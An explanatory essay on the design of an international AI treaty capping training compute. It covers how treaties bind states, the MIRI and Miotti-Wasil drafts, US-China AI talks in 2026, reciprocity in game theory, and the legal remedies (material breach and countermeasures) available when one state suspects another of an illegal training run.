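# Reciprocity, specificity and dispute settlement in an international AI treaty

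## What an AI treaty is and which questions of design it leaves open

An AI treaty is an agreement between states, binding under international law, that limits or regulates how they and the companies on their territory build and use artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe opened one such treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. States that join it promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention does not limit how powerful a system may become. Researchers who fear far more capable systems have been drafting treaties with such a limit since 2023, but no state has adopted one.

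Those drafts describe in detail what states should restrict, including large training runs, stocks of specialised chips and some kinds of research. They give less detail on what would make a government comply once it had joined. Governments have faced that problem before, in treaties on nuclear weapons, tariffs, the ozone layer and the treatment of prisoners. Their experience is relevant to whether states comply because they expect others to reciprocate, whether exact wording leaves a treaty with fewer members, and who decides when one state accuses another of breaking the treaty.

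### How a treaty comes to bind a state

International law has no legislature, so a state takes on treaty duties only by consenting to them. Consent usually comes in steps, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out. The United States has never ratified that convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Negotiators settle a text and representatives sign it. For most major treaties, signature obliges a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound by the text.

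A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally telling the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding. It must first get whatever approval its constitution requires. The American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The government then submits a document stating its acceptance to the treaty's depositary, often the Secretary-General of the United Nations. States that did not sign in time can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect.

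Even then the treaty has to enter into force, which happens once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it. This can take decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China signed it that year but have not ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. A *party* is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Only parties have obligations under the treaty. They must perform it in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

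A party can also leave a treaty on the terms its text allows. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires a leaving state to give three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events it believes have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea invoked that clause in 2003. A state that leaves has no future duties under the treaty but remains responsible for its earlier violations.

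No authority above states polices treaties, so enforcement falls mostly to the other parties, which can publicise a violation, retaliate, suspend their own obligations or withdraw. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to carry out a judgment. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. International inspectors enter a nuclear plant with the host state's consent, and afterwards they can only report what they find.

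### Two drafts

The more elaborate of the two drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes delaying artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it without risking catastrophe. That might take decades. Present-day applications would stay in use. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used to train a model. They would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbid anyone to keep more than a small cluster of advanced chips outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research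 that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members and room to add others. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that few states have to agree before the rules can change. Beneath it, a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The design assumes that the parties do not trust one another, so the United States and China would each keep checking the other by their own means as well as through the shared verification system. If a state went ahead regardless, the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt the project if necessary. Scher and colleagues list the plan's drawbacks, which are that it would give up useful capabilities, surrender the American lead, and might expose secrets to inspectors. They also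 concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they outline stages for building up to it.

The older draft is shorter and leaves more to be decided later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out fourteen articles, partly modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Parties would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which would also start at 10^24 FLOP, and human-level or superhuman AI at any scale. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and their leaders would have a hotline for AI emergencies.

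The treaty commits its parties only to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency to verify compliance, adjust the limits and research how to control powerful systems. They would also negotiate a protocol to let independent evaluators investigate inside a country. Until those talks succeeded, states would declare their own large concentrations of hardware and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers hold vetoes.

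The final clauses of the Miotti text look routine but could have large effects. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, so any two states could start it, even two with no AI industry, and it would then bind only those two. As in the non-proliferation treaty, a state could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it would have to give six months' notice instead of three. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, the notice period is about as long as the lead that a departing state might hope to regain or widen.

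### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a treaty. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, the first under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry told reporters (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). By then, American officials were promoting an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which Sedensky (2026) described in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

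At the end of that visit, on 25 and 26 September, each government published its own account. The passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. Both record a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November 2026". The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government continued to write "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on Trump's term. The difference is harmless in press statements, but in a treaty the name and definition of the technology would determine what the duties cover.

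The announcements of a US-China AI safety channel are press statements. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. No state ratified or became a party to anything. Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) still thought such working-level contacts could stop a problem from escalating. But because neither government has spelled out any duties, neither can accuse the other of violating one.

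Public statements did not specify who would staff the U.S.-China alert channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chinese negotiators seem aware of these gaps. People close to their side told the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that time had run short in September and that the two governments meant to take up the particulars in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account expected the talks to cover what makes a risk "major", which incidents a government must report and how fast, and what happens to one that fails to report. Even a hotline therefore raises questions about exact wording and the consequences of a breach.

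It is unclear whether the November round took place or what it produced. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two sides should discuss next, still described the dialogue as due that month. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only the American account of this agreement. In the same week, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).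 The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. On this record, an understanding between the two governments looks possible, and much closer than a treaty open to all states.

The United Nations has wider membership but is no nearer to a binding limit. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel writes assessments and the dialogue produces summaries of discussion, but neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The process closest to a legal text concerns autonomous weapons. Since 2023 a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has had the task of agreeing on elements of an instrument by consensus by 2026. Its mandate leaves open whether the instrument would be binding and does not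 cover the training of general-purpose models.

### State A accuses state B

To illustrate the gaps, suppose a treaty similar to the two drafts is in force. Its parties are States A and B, which both have large AI industries, and several dozen other states. The treaty forbids using more than 10^24 FLOP to train any model.

Two years into the treaty, A's intelligence service finds a building in B that does not appear in B's declarations. Its power consumption is consistent with about a thousand H100s, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s. Running at half their nominal speed, that many chips would reach the limit in a little over three weeks, and the building has been drawing power for four months. Then a company in B starts using a model that A's experts think nobody could have made within the limit. A also has an informant inside the company whom it does not want to expose.

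When A asks for an explanation, B replies that the chips in the building were running existing models to answer customers' queries, which the treaty allows. B says the impressive new model is an old one that the company improved through several further rounds of training, each well below the limit. It adds that A has been looking for an excuse to start training again. A cannot easily tell from outside whether the chips were training a model or running one, a distinction that Scher and colleagues make the starting point of chip monitoring. B may be lying, or its account may be true and somebody may have forgotten to declare the building.

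A could protest, stop sharing data, cut off chip exports, give notice of withdrawal, or start a forbidden training run of its own. Some of these acts are lawful whatever B has done, but others are lawful only if B really did break the treaty, so a mistaken A would itself become the violator. B presumably knew that A could respond in kind, and if that prospect did not deter B, it is unclear when it ever would. It is also unclear what the dozens of parties that kept to the limit are supposed to do while the two largest are in dispute.

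B's defence depends on whether several rounds of training count as one. If the treaty does not define this, B may have avoided the limit without violating it. Negotiators could have prevented this with a longer, more exact definition, but B, or another state whose membership mattered, might then have refused to join.

Another open question is who decides whether a party has broken the treaty. Somebody has to establish what happened in the building, which requires access to it, and somebody has to rule on what the limit covers. A council made up only of A and B has no majority when they disagree. The Miotti text has one sentence on disputes. Writers on AI treaties have given far more thought to detecting violations than to judging them. Meanwhile, A must choose its response based on evidence that it will not show and that B disputes.

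## What reciprocity is and how it keeps states to an agreement

Reciprocity means returning cooperation for cooperation and breach for breach. It gives states a reason to keep an agreement even without a world government to enforce it. If State B believes that State A will respect a limit on training AI models only as long as B does, B can comply out of self-interest, without trusting A or caring about the law. B only has to prefer that both states respect the limit rather than neither, and to expect that A would discover any cheating and react.

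That reasoning can fail. B may think it can gain enough from cheating before A notices, or A may punish B for a violation it did not commit. In a treaty with a hundred parties, A may also find no way to punish B without harming the other ninety-eight. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely how these failures undermine cooperation, mostly using simple models from game theory.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

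Writers on trade, diplomacy and game theory long used "reciprocity" in different senses. *Reciprocity in international relations* (Keohane, 1986) separates two of them. *Specific reciprocity* is an exchange of specified, roughly equal acts between particular states. For example, two governments each agree to scrap a hundred missiles, and each will stop if the other stops. *Diffuse reciprocity* is general good conduct by a state that expects the group as a whole to return it over time. Nobody keeps an exact account, and a sense of obligation partly takes the place of one.

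Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic with social exchange. Somebody who buys a ladder pays a stated price and needs no trust in the seller, while somebody who borrows a neighbour's ladder pays nothing but takes on a vague duty to be helpful later, perhaps to a different neighbour. A specific exchange depends on what one partner does, whereas diffuse reciprocity can survive a single cheat because members cooperate as long as the group as a whole keeps functioning.

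Trade policy has used both kinds of reciprocity. Many trade treaties contain a most-favoured-nation clause, in which a country promises its partner the lowest tariff it offers anyone. Until 1923 the United States interpreted such clauses conditionally. If it lowered a duty for France in return for a French concession, Germany could have the lower duty only by offering something equivalent. It then switched to the unconditional version, under which Germany would get the lower duty without offering anything in return. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, combined the two. Its members used specific reciprocity to bargain over tariff cuts, one concession for another, and then extended the results to all members.

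Keohane thought both kinds were imperfect ways to secure cooperation, and saw trade arrangements of this sort as attempts to combine some of the benefits of both. Specific reciprocity protects a state from exploitation, but the partners have to agree on what counts as equal, and each government tends to value its own concessions more highly than the other side does. Diffuse reciprocity avoids that disagreement but lets some members take more than they give.

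### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Fear of losing the other side's cooperation is only one reason for a self-interested state to comply. In *How International Law Works* (2008), Andrew Guzman, a law professor at Berkeley, assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for law, and gives three reasons they might still comply. The political scientist Alexander Thompson summarises them as reciprocity (the fear that others will stop cooperating in turn), retaliation (the fear that others will punish), and reputation (the need to look trustworthy to find partners later).

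Reciprocity differs from retaliation in whether the response itself leaves the responding state worse off, though the two can look alike from outside. A state that reciprocates stops doing its part because it gains nothing by continuing once its partner has stopped, and the cheater has every reason to expect this. A state that retaliates makes itself worse off in order to hurt the cheater. A ban on exports, for example, deprives the country's own companies of sales. Once the cheating has done its harm, a government may therefore prefer to let the matter drop, and a cheater that foresees this will not be deterred. Governments that retaliate anyway usually do so to make their next threat believable.

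Whether a response is reciprocity or punishment depends on the payoffs, and people disagree about those. Many governments treat their own tariffs as an advantage that they give up only for something in return, and on that view restoring a tariff is reciprocity. Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, argued in a 1984 lecture that Keohane quotes that it makes no economic sense for a country to answer foreign barriers by making its own economy less efficient. If Dunkel was right, a country that restores a tariff harms itself to punish others. Keohane replied that the step might still be politically prudent, because holding back one's own tariff cuts can induce other countries to bring theirs forward.

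Reputation works through states that took no part in the dispute. A government with a record of cheating finds fewer partners, or has to accept closer inspection before other states will sign. Guzman relies heavily on reputation where the other two forces are weak. But outsiders have to learn of the breach, believe the accusation, and think the breach predicts how the state will behave in future agreements. A government that breaks a fishing agreement may still be a reliable military ally, and voters may since have replaced the government that cheated.

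Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation could all put pressure on State B, which State A suspects of housing an illegal training run in an undeclared building. A could reciprocate by starting a forbidden run of its own, or retaliate by cutting off chip exports at a cost to its own chipmakers. The law of treaties restricts both responses. The damage to B's reputation might lead other governments to insist on tougher inspections in their next agreement with B, but only if they believed A, and A will not show them its evidence.

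### The condition for cooperation

Game theorists study the logic of reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version used in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 point if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the other player gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). The order T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

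If the game is played only once, both players defect. The same happens if both know how many rounds they will play. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Keohane notes that this argument is fragile, since even a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational in a game of known length. Most treaties have no end date anyway, so states can make their future cooperation depend on what happens now.

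How much states care about the future matters a great deal. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one point in the next period. A government may have a low *d* if it faces an election or doubts that the treaty will last. Suppose that each state cooperates until it sees the other cheat and then defects forever, and that states detect cheating only after *k* periods.

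A state that always complies earns R in every period. The value of that stream today is

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats earns T for *k* periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P d^k / (1 − d).

Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if R / (1 − d) is no smaller than that sum. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P d^k, or, rearranged,

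d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator, T − R, is what a cheater gains in each period before discovery. The denominator, T − P, is how far its payoff falls when the punishment starts. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fraction is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. The table shows the lowest discount factor that keeps a state honest for several delays, and what cheating would earn a state whose discount factor is 0.8. For that state, permanent compliance is worth 15 points.

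| Periods before the other side sees the cheating | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Value of cheating if d = 0.8 (compliance: 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 21.6 |

If discovery takes one period, even a government that values the next period at half of this one will comply. If it takes four, the government has to value the next period at about 84 percent of this one. The punishment is equally severe and certain in both cases, but with slower detection it arrives after the cheater has gained more, so it weighs less in the decision. A state that values the next period at 80 percent of this one would cheat under four-period detection even if it knew it would be caught.

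Speed of detection therefore matters as much in an arms treaty as the severity of the response. Axelrod likewise wrote that arms control agreements can be stable only if the parties can detect violations before the accumulated gains exceed what the victim's response could cancel. Detection need not be certain, however. Suppose a cheater with a discount factor of 0.8 faces a one-in-four chance of exposure in each period. Its expected return from cheating is 15 points, the same as from compliance, so any higher chance of exposure would make compliance the better choice.

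The formula leaves out S because the victim's losses do not enter the cheater's calculation. But the victim gets nothing for as long as the cheating stays hidden, so a cautious government might stay out of a treaty that its partner would have kept. The derivation also assumes that the payoffs stay the same from period to period. If a few periods of cheating could give the cheater a lasting advantage, as some people expect of advanced AI, the victim might no longer be able to punish it.

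### Tit-for-tat and misread signals

Permanent punishment makes the algebra easier but would be reckless between real governments, which can mistake compliance for cheating. If each of two states had a 1 percent chance of making that mistake in each period, a false alarm would permanently end their cooperation after about fifty periods on average. Axelrod's best-known results concern a milder rule, tit for tat.

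Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another, with 200 moves per game. Fourteen entered, and the winner was tit-for-tat, the shortest program, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament. The 62 new entrants could study those results, but tit-for-tat won again. It never outscored the opponent it was playing, but it had the highest total score because most opponents did well by cooperating with it.

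Milder punishment deters less. A state facing tit-for-tat could cheat once, accept one round of punishment and go back to cooperating. It would get T now and S in the next period, instead of R in both. Cheating this way leaves the state no better off only if d is at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is two thirds with Axelrod's payoffs. Under permanent punishment with equally quick detection, the threshold is one half.

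Tit-for-tat gives two states a way to resume cooperation after they have retaliated against each other, but it works poorly if the retaliation began with an error. For example, State A might misread State B's cooperation as a defection while both are cooperating.

| Period | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates, but thinks B defected | cooperates |
| 2 | defects, to answer period 1 | cooperates |
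| 3 | cooperates | defects, to answer period 2 |
| 4 | defects, to answer period 3 | cooperates |

From then on they take turns punishing each other, and each can point to a real defection that it is answering. They average 2.5 points per period instead of 3. Axelrod calls this the echo effect. Only another mistake can end it. If B overlooks one of A's defections, both go back to cooperating. But if A misreads B again at the wrong moment, both defect until one of them makes a further error.

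Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive any given choice. Defection rose considerably, but to Axelrod's surprise tit-for-tat still came first. Many of its rivals were less forgiving and recovered from conflict less often. Tit-for-tat does not come first under every kind of noise, and where errors do more damage, players who cooperate somewhat more than their partners tend to do better. Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu later compared several remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. A *generous* player lets some defections pass, such as one in ten. A *contrite* player that has defected by accident accepts the other side's punishment without retaliating. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to errors, while contrition restored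 cooperation even faster against those who had.

The errors in that comparison were slips in carrying out a choice, where the player at fault can know that it is at fault. Treaty disputes are often about perception. In the table, A sincerely believes that B started it, so A sees no reason to apologise, and neither does B, which did nothing wrong. Generosity still works because it does not depend on knowing who was to blame. Contrition would work only if somebody established what B had done in period 1 and convinced A of it.

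A government can also limit the cycle of retaliation by responding with less than it suffered. Axelrod cites a proposal that NATO should automatically move one American division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised there. If both sides kept to that ratio, nine Soviet divisions would lead to three American ones, then one Soviet division, and the exchange would end. If each side matched the other one for one, the exchange would continue indefinitely. A smaller response deters somewhat less, and no single ratio suits every treaty.

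A government that waits until it is sure of a violation before responding risks encouraging more violations. Axelrod began the project believing that players should be slow to anger, but the tournaments changed his mind. The longer a defection goes unanswered, the more the other player learns that it can gain by defecting, and the larger the eventual response must be. Axelrod advised the United States to respond early each time the Soviet Union probed the limits of their agreements, as it seemed at times to be doing. However, people who play the game for money are noticeably slower to punish a first defection when random errors are built in, which seems sensible because the defection may not have been deliberate. An early but small response would go some way to meeting both concerns.

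Axelrod's tournaments show that selfish players can cooperate without any authority over them, and which features of their dealings make cooperation more or less likely. They are not evidence about how governments behave, because they pitted programs against one another with payoffs that Axelrod had chosen, and the entrants knew exactly which moves counted as defection. In the same issue of *International Organization* as Keohane's article, the political scientist Joanne Gowa objected that states are less selfish than the players in the game and share more institutions, and that the model includes too little about domestic politics. Axelrod had already conceded part of this, listing ideology, bureaucratic politics and leadership among the things the game leaves out.

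States also have to agree on what defection is. James Morrow, a political scientist who studies the laws of war, argues in draft chapters for New York University's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* that a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing. Each party must find that complying is its best reply to what the others do, and all must share an understanding of how the others will act. A public, ratified text helps to create that understanding. States A and B lack it on one important point, because their treaty does not settle whether several rounds of training count as one. B could keep training, believing that it was cooperating, while A counted every new round as a breach.

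### Punishing one state in a large group

The examples so far have had only two players. With many, reciprocity faces what Keohane and Axelrod call the "sanctioning problem". To sustain it, states have to identify whoever cheated, aim the punishment at that state, and have enough reason to carry it out. Each of these gets harder as the group grows, and punishing only the cheater may be impossible if the treaty protects something that everybody shares.

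In a hypothetical climate treaty with a hundred parties, each state's emissions cuts cost it 1 unit and give every party, itself included, a benefit of 0.05 units. If all comply, each receives 5 units of benefit at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 4. If one state stops cutting, it still receives 4.95 units from the other ninety-nine and pays nothing, so cheating leaves it 0.95 units better off than complying.

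Now suppose that another party responds by also stopping its cuts. The cheater loses 0.05, but so does each of the ninety-eight states that did nothing wrong, so about 99 percent of the harm falls on them. Nineteen states would have to stop cutting to wipe out the cheater's gain, and each of the eighty that kept cutting would lose as much from the punishment as the cheater did.

All ninety-nine could threaten to stop cooperating at once, which would be punishment enough because it would leave the cheater with nothing. But each of them still comes out 3.95 ahead if they overlook the cheating and keep cooperating, and the cheater can guess that they won't give that up to punish one state. In the two-player game, the victim's threat is easy to believe because defecting in reply raises its own payoff from 0 to 1.

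A government can withhold tariff cuts from one country at a time. If Brazil breaks a promise to Japan, Japan can raise its duties on Brazilian goods without raising them on anyone else's. Exporters in other countries may even gain some business. A trade treaty with a hundred members has 4,950 pairs of states, and each pair can therefore play something close to Axelrod's two-player game. A stable climate can't be divided this way, because no country can provide it to Japan without also providing it to Brazil.

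Rules can change whether a good can be withheld from states that don't cooperate. A tariff cut under an unconditional most-favoured-nation clause goes to every member, including those that offered nothing for it, while under the old conditional clause a country had to give something in return. Keohane credits the political scientist Kenneth Oye with the idea of "privatization", which means arranging cooperation so that only the states that cooperate gain from it. Climate negotiators could try something similar by tying emission cuts to trade privileges, which they can withdraw from a single offender. The punishment would then fall on the offender alone, but it would be a form of retaliation, which also harms the state that carries it out. Each party would therefore prefer that another party did the punishing.

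The remaining force, reputation, does not require anyone to harm the innocent, but its strength is disputed. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls Guzman's book extremely useful but argues that none of the three forces really explains compliance with some multilateral treaties. Its example is the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, and it notes that Guzman, too, thinks reciprocity and retaliation are not very effective among many states. They would be weak under the Rome Statute because, if one member shelters a suspected war criminal, the others gain nothing by sheltering suspects of their own. States may still comply with such treaties because they believe in them, or because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway, but neither motive depends much on what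 other parties do.

In how well reciprocity works, a limit on weapons or AI training falls between trade and climate agreements. Two leading powers can watch each other and respond to each other's conduct, much as Axelrod's players do. But if one power responded to the other's breach by starting a forbidden training run, the dozens of parties that had kept to the limit would face two states in breach instead of one.

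## What the law allows a state to do when another breaks a treaty

A state that responds to another's forbidden training run with one of its own does not always break the treaty. Under the law of treaties, a serious violation by one party can release the responding state from its obligations. Under the law of state responsibility, those obligations remain in force, but a state is excused for temporarily not performing them to bring the violator back into compliance. Both rules require that a violation took place, and in most disputes no court has jurisdiction to decide whether one did.

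### Suspending or ending the treaty

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies only to a *material breach*, which means either rejecting the treaty's obligations without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. The definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. Any training run above the limit would therefore probably qualify, because limiting training runs is the treaty's purpose.

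An undeclared building is a harder case. If State B's officials forgot to list it, State A would have to show that declarations are themselves essential. It would have a good argument under the MIRI draft, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If A and B had agreed on the cap between themselves and B broke it, A could end the agreement and train whatever it liked. With more parties, the rest have interests too, and Article 60 allows three responses:

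- The other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everybody.
- A party that the breach "specially" affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself, towards everyone, if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others.

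The last rule suits disarmament treaties, because a country that scrapped its missiles because its neighbours scrapped theirs cannot rearm against only one of them. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gives disarmament treaties and nuclear-free zones as examples in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility. The commentary describes the right as one to "terminate or suspend", but the convention allows a single party only to suspend the treaty.

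Article 60 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. If one army kills its prisoners of war, the other still may not kill the prisoners it holds. A treaty that caps AI training is not a humanitarian treaty, so the exception would rarely matter. It might not cover the clauses Scher and colleagues propose to give whistleblowers asylum and protect them from retaliation. If it doesn't, whistleblowers would have to rely on human rights law, which continues to apply if a government suspends an AI treaty.

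A breach does not automatically end a treaty. A would have to notify the other parties in writing of what it proposed to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. A would certainly plead urgency, because a thousand H100s could complete three more runs at the limit in three months. If B objected, the two would have to seek a peaceful solution. If they found none within twelve months, either could start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, which ends in a non-binding report.

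The United States and China, the two governments most likely to have this dispute, have not accepted the whole procedure. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and China joined in 1997 with a reservation against Article 66, which contains the conciliation step. But the International Court of Justice held that same year that the rules on notice broadly reflect customary law, so neither government could simply announce that the treaty was over.

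Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and acts as though the treaty is still in force can lose the right to suspend the treaty over that breach. A government might lose this right if its intelligence service kept the evidence secret for years to protect an informant.

While a treaty is suspended, the parties must also refrain from acts that would obstruct its resumption. A government can reverse a tariff increase made during a trade dispute, but if A trained a far more capable model during the suspension, its engineers would keep what they had learned even if they later deleted the model. B could argue that the training run made it impossible to restore the bargain, but no court has ruled on anything similar.

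### Countermeasures

A may prefer to keep the treaty in force and put pressure on B through a *countermeasure*. This is an act, short of force, that would normally violate A's duties to B, but that the law excuses because B broke the law first and A is trying to make it comply. The United States relied on this rule in 2023 when it withheld New START data from Russia. The commission codified the conditions in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals treat much of them as customary law.

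Many hostile acts need no legal excuse. If no treaty obliges A to sell chips to B, A may stop selling them for any reason. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful conduct *retorsion*. A countermeasure does need an excuse, but any breach can provide one, whereas Article 60 requires a material breach.

The breach must be B's own. A government is generally not responsible for what a private company does unless the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem by requiring each party to prevent forbidden training runs on its territory, so that a government's failure to stop the company is itself a breach. The articles also matter for B's claim that its company trained the model in several rounds, each below the limit. A series of acts can amount to one violation, but only if the obligation defines them as wrongful in aggregate. If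 the treaty measured each round separately, A could not rely on general law to add them together.

Only an injured state clearly has the right to take countermeasures. A state is injured if B owed the broken duty to it individually. It is also injured if B owed the duty to a group that includes it, and the breach either affected that state in particular or radically changed the position of every member other than B. The commission's example of a particular effect is pollution of the high seas that washes up on one country's beaches. Other members of the group may still demand that B stop, promise not to do it again and make amends to the victims. The law is unsettled on whether they may also take countermeasures, a practice the commission called "embryonic". The dozens of parties that kept to the limit may therefore be able to do little more than make these demands.

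An injured state must first call on the violator to comply. It must then announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may act at once if that is necessary to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They must stop when the violator complies, or when the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court with power to bind both sides. They may not involve the threat or use of force, infringe fundamental human rights, or set aside any procedure the two states have for settling disputes. A treaty can replace these rules with its own, as the World Trade Organization's members did when they agreed to seek authorisation before retaliating.

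International courts and tribunals have decided cases on proportionality. Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful. In another case, France stopped Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris. The United States moved to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal accepted that response in 1978. *Countermeasures*, the commission's commentary on this part of the articles, cites the 1978 case to show that a response involving the same or a closely related duty is more likely to be lawful. By that standard, A could stop giving B data about its own data centres, and it could supply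 the missing data later.

A would be acting at its own risk, because the commission rejected the idea that an honest belief in the other side's guilt is enough. Proving a violation can be hard. Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup and defended the tax as a response to American violations of the North American Free Trade Agreement. When an American producer, Corn Products International, brought a claim against Mexico, the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the United States and so could not determine whether it had broken the agreement. The tribunal rejected Mexico's defence in 2008, partly for that reason. A would have the same difficulty proving a violation if it refused to show its evidence.

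### Does breaking a training cap release everyone?

Many duties in an AI treaty would be owed by one state to another. When state A admits state B's inspectors to a data centre, it owes that access to B, much as a government owes the protection of an embassy to the country that sent the diplomats. Lawyers describe treaties made up of such duties as bundles of bilateral relations. The 10^24 FLOP cap cannot work this way, because A cannot exceed it towards one state while complying with it towards another.

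Still, one state's breach of a duty owed to everyone does not necessarily release the other states from it. The commission distinguishes promises that depend on one another, as in disarmament, from many human rights and environmental duties, which each state must perform whatever the others do. For example, if one country dumps toxic waste in the ocean, its neighbours still may not dump theirs.

A training cap could resemble either of these, depending on why governments want it. A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival accepts the cap only because the rival does, as in disarmament. A government that mainly fears losing control of the technology, the concern behind the MIRI draft, has as much reason to hold back after B cheats as before, since a second dangerous run would only add to the risk. For that government, the cap is more like the ban on dumping. Negotiators in Washington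 and Beijing would probably have both fears, but it is hard to imagine either government accepting a cap it had to keep while the other openly ignored it. The disarmament comparison therefore seems better for a large violation.

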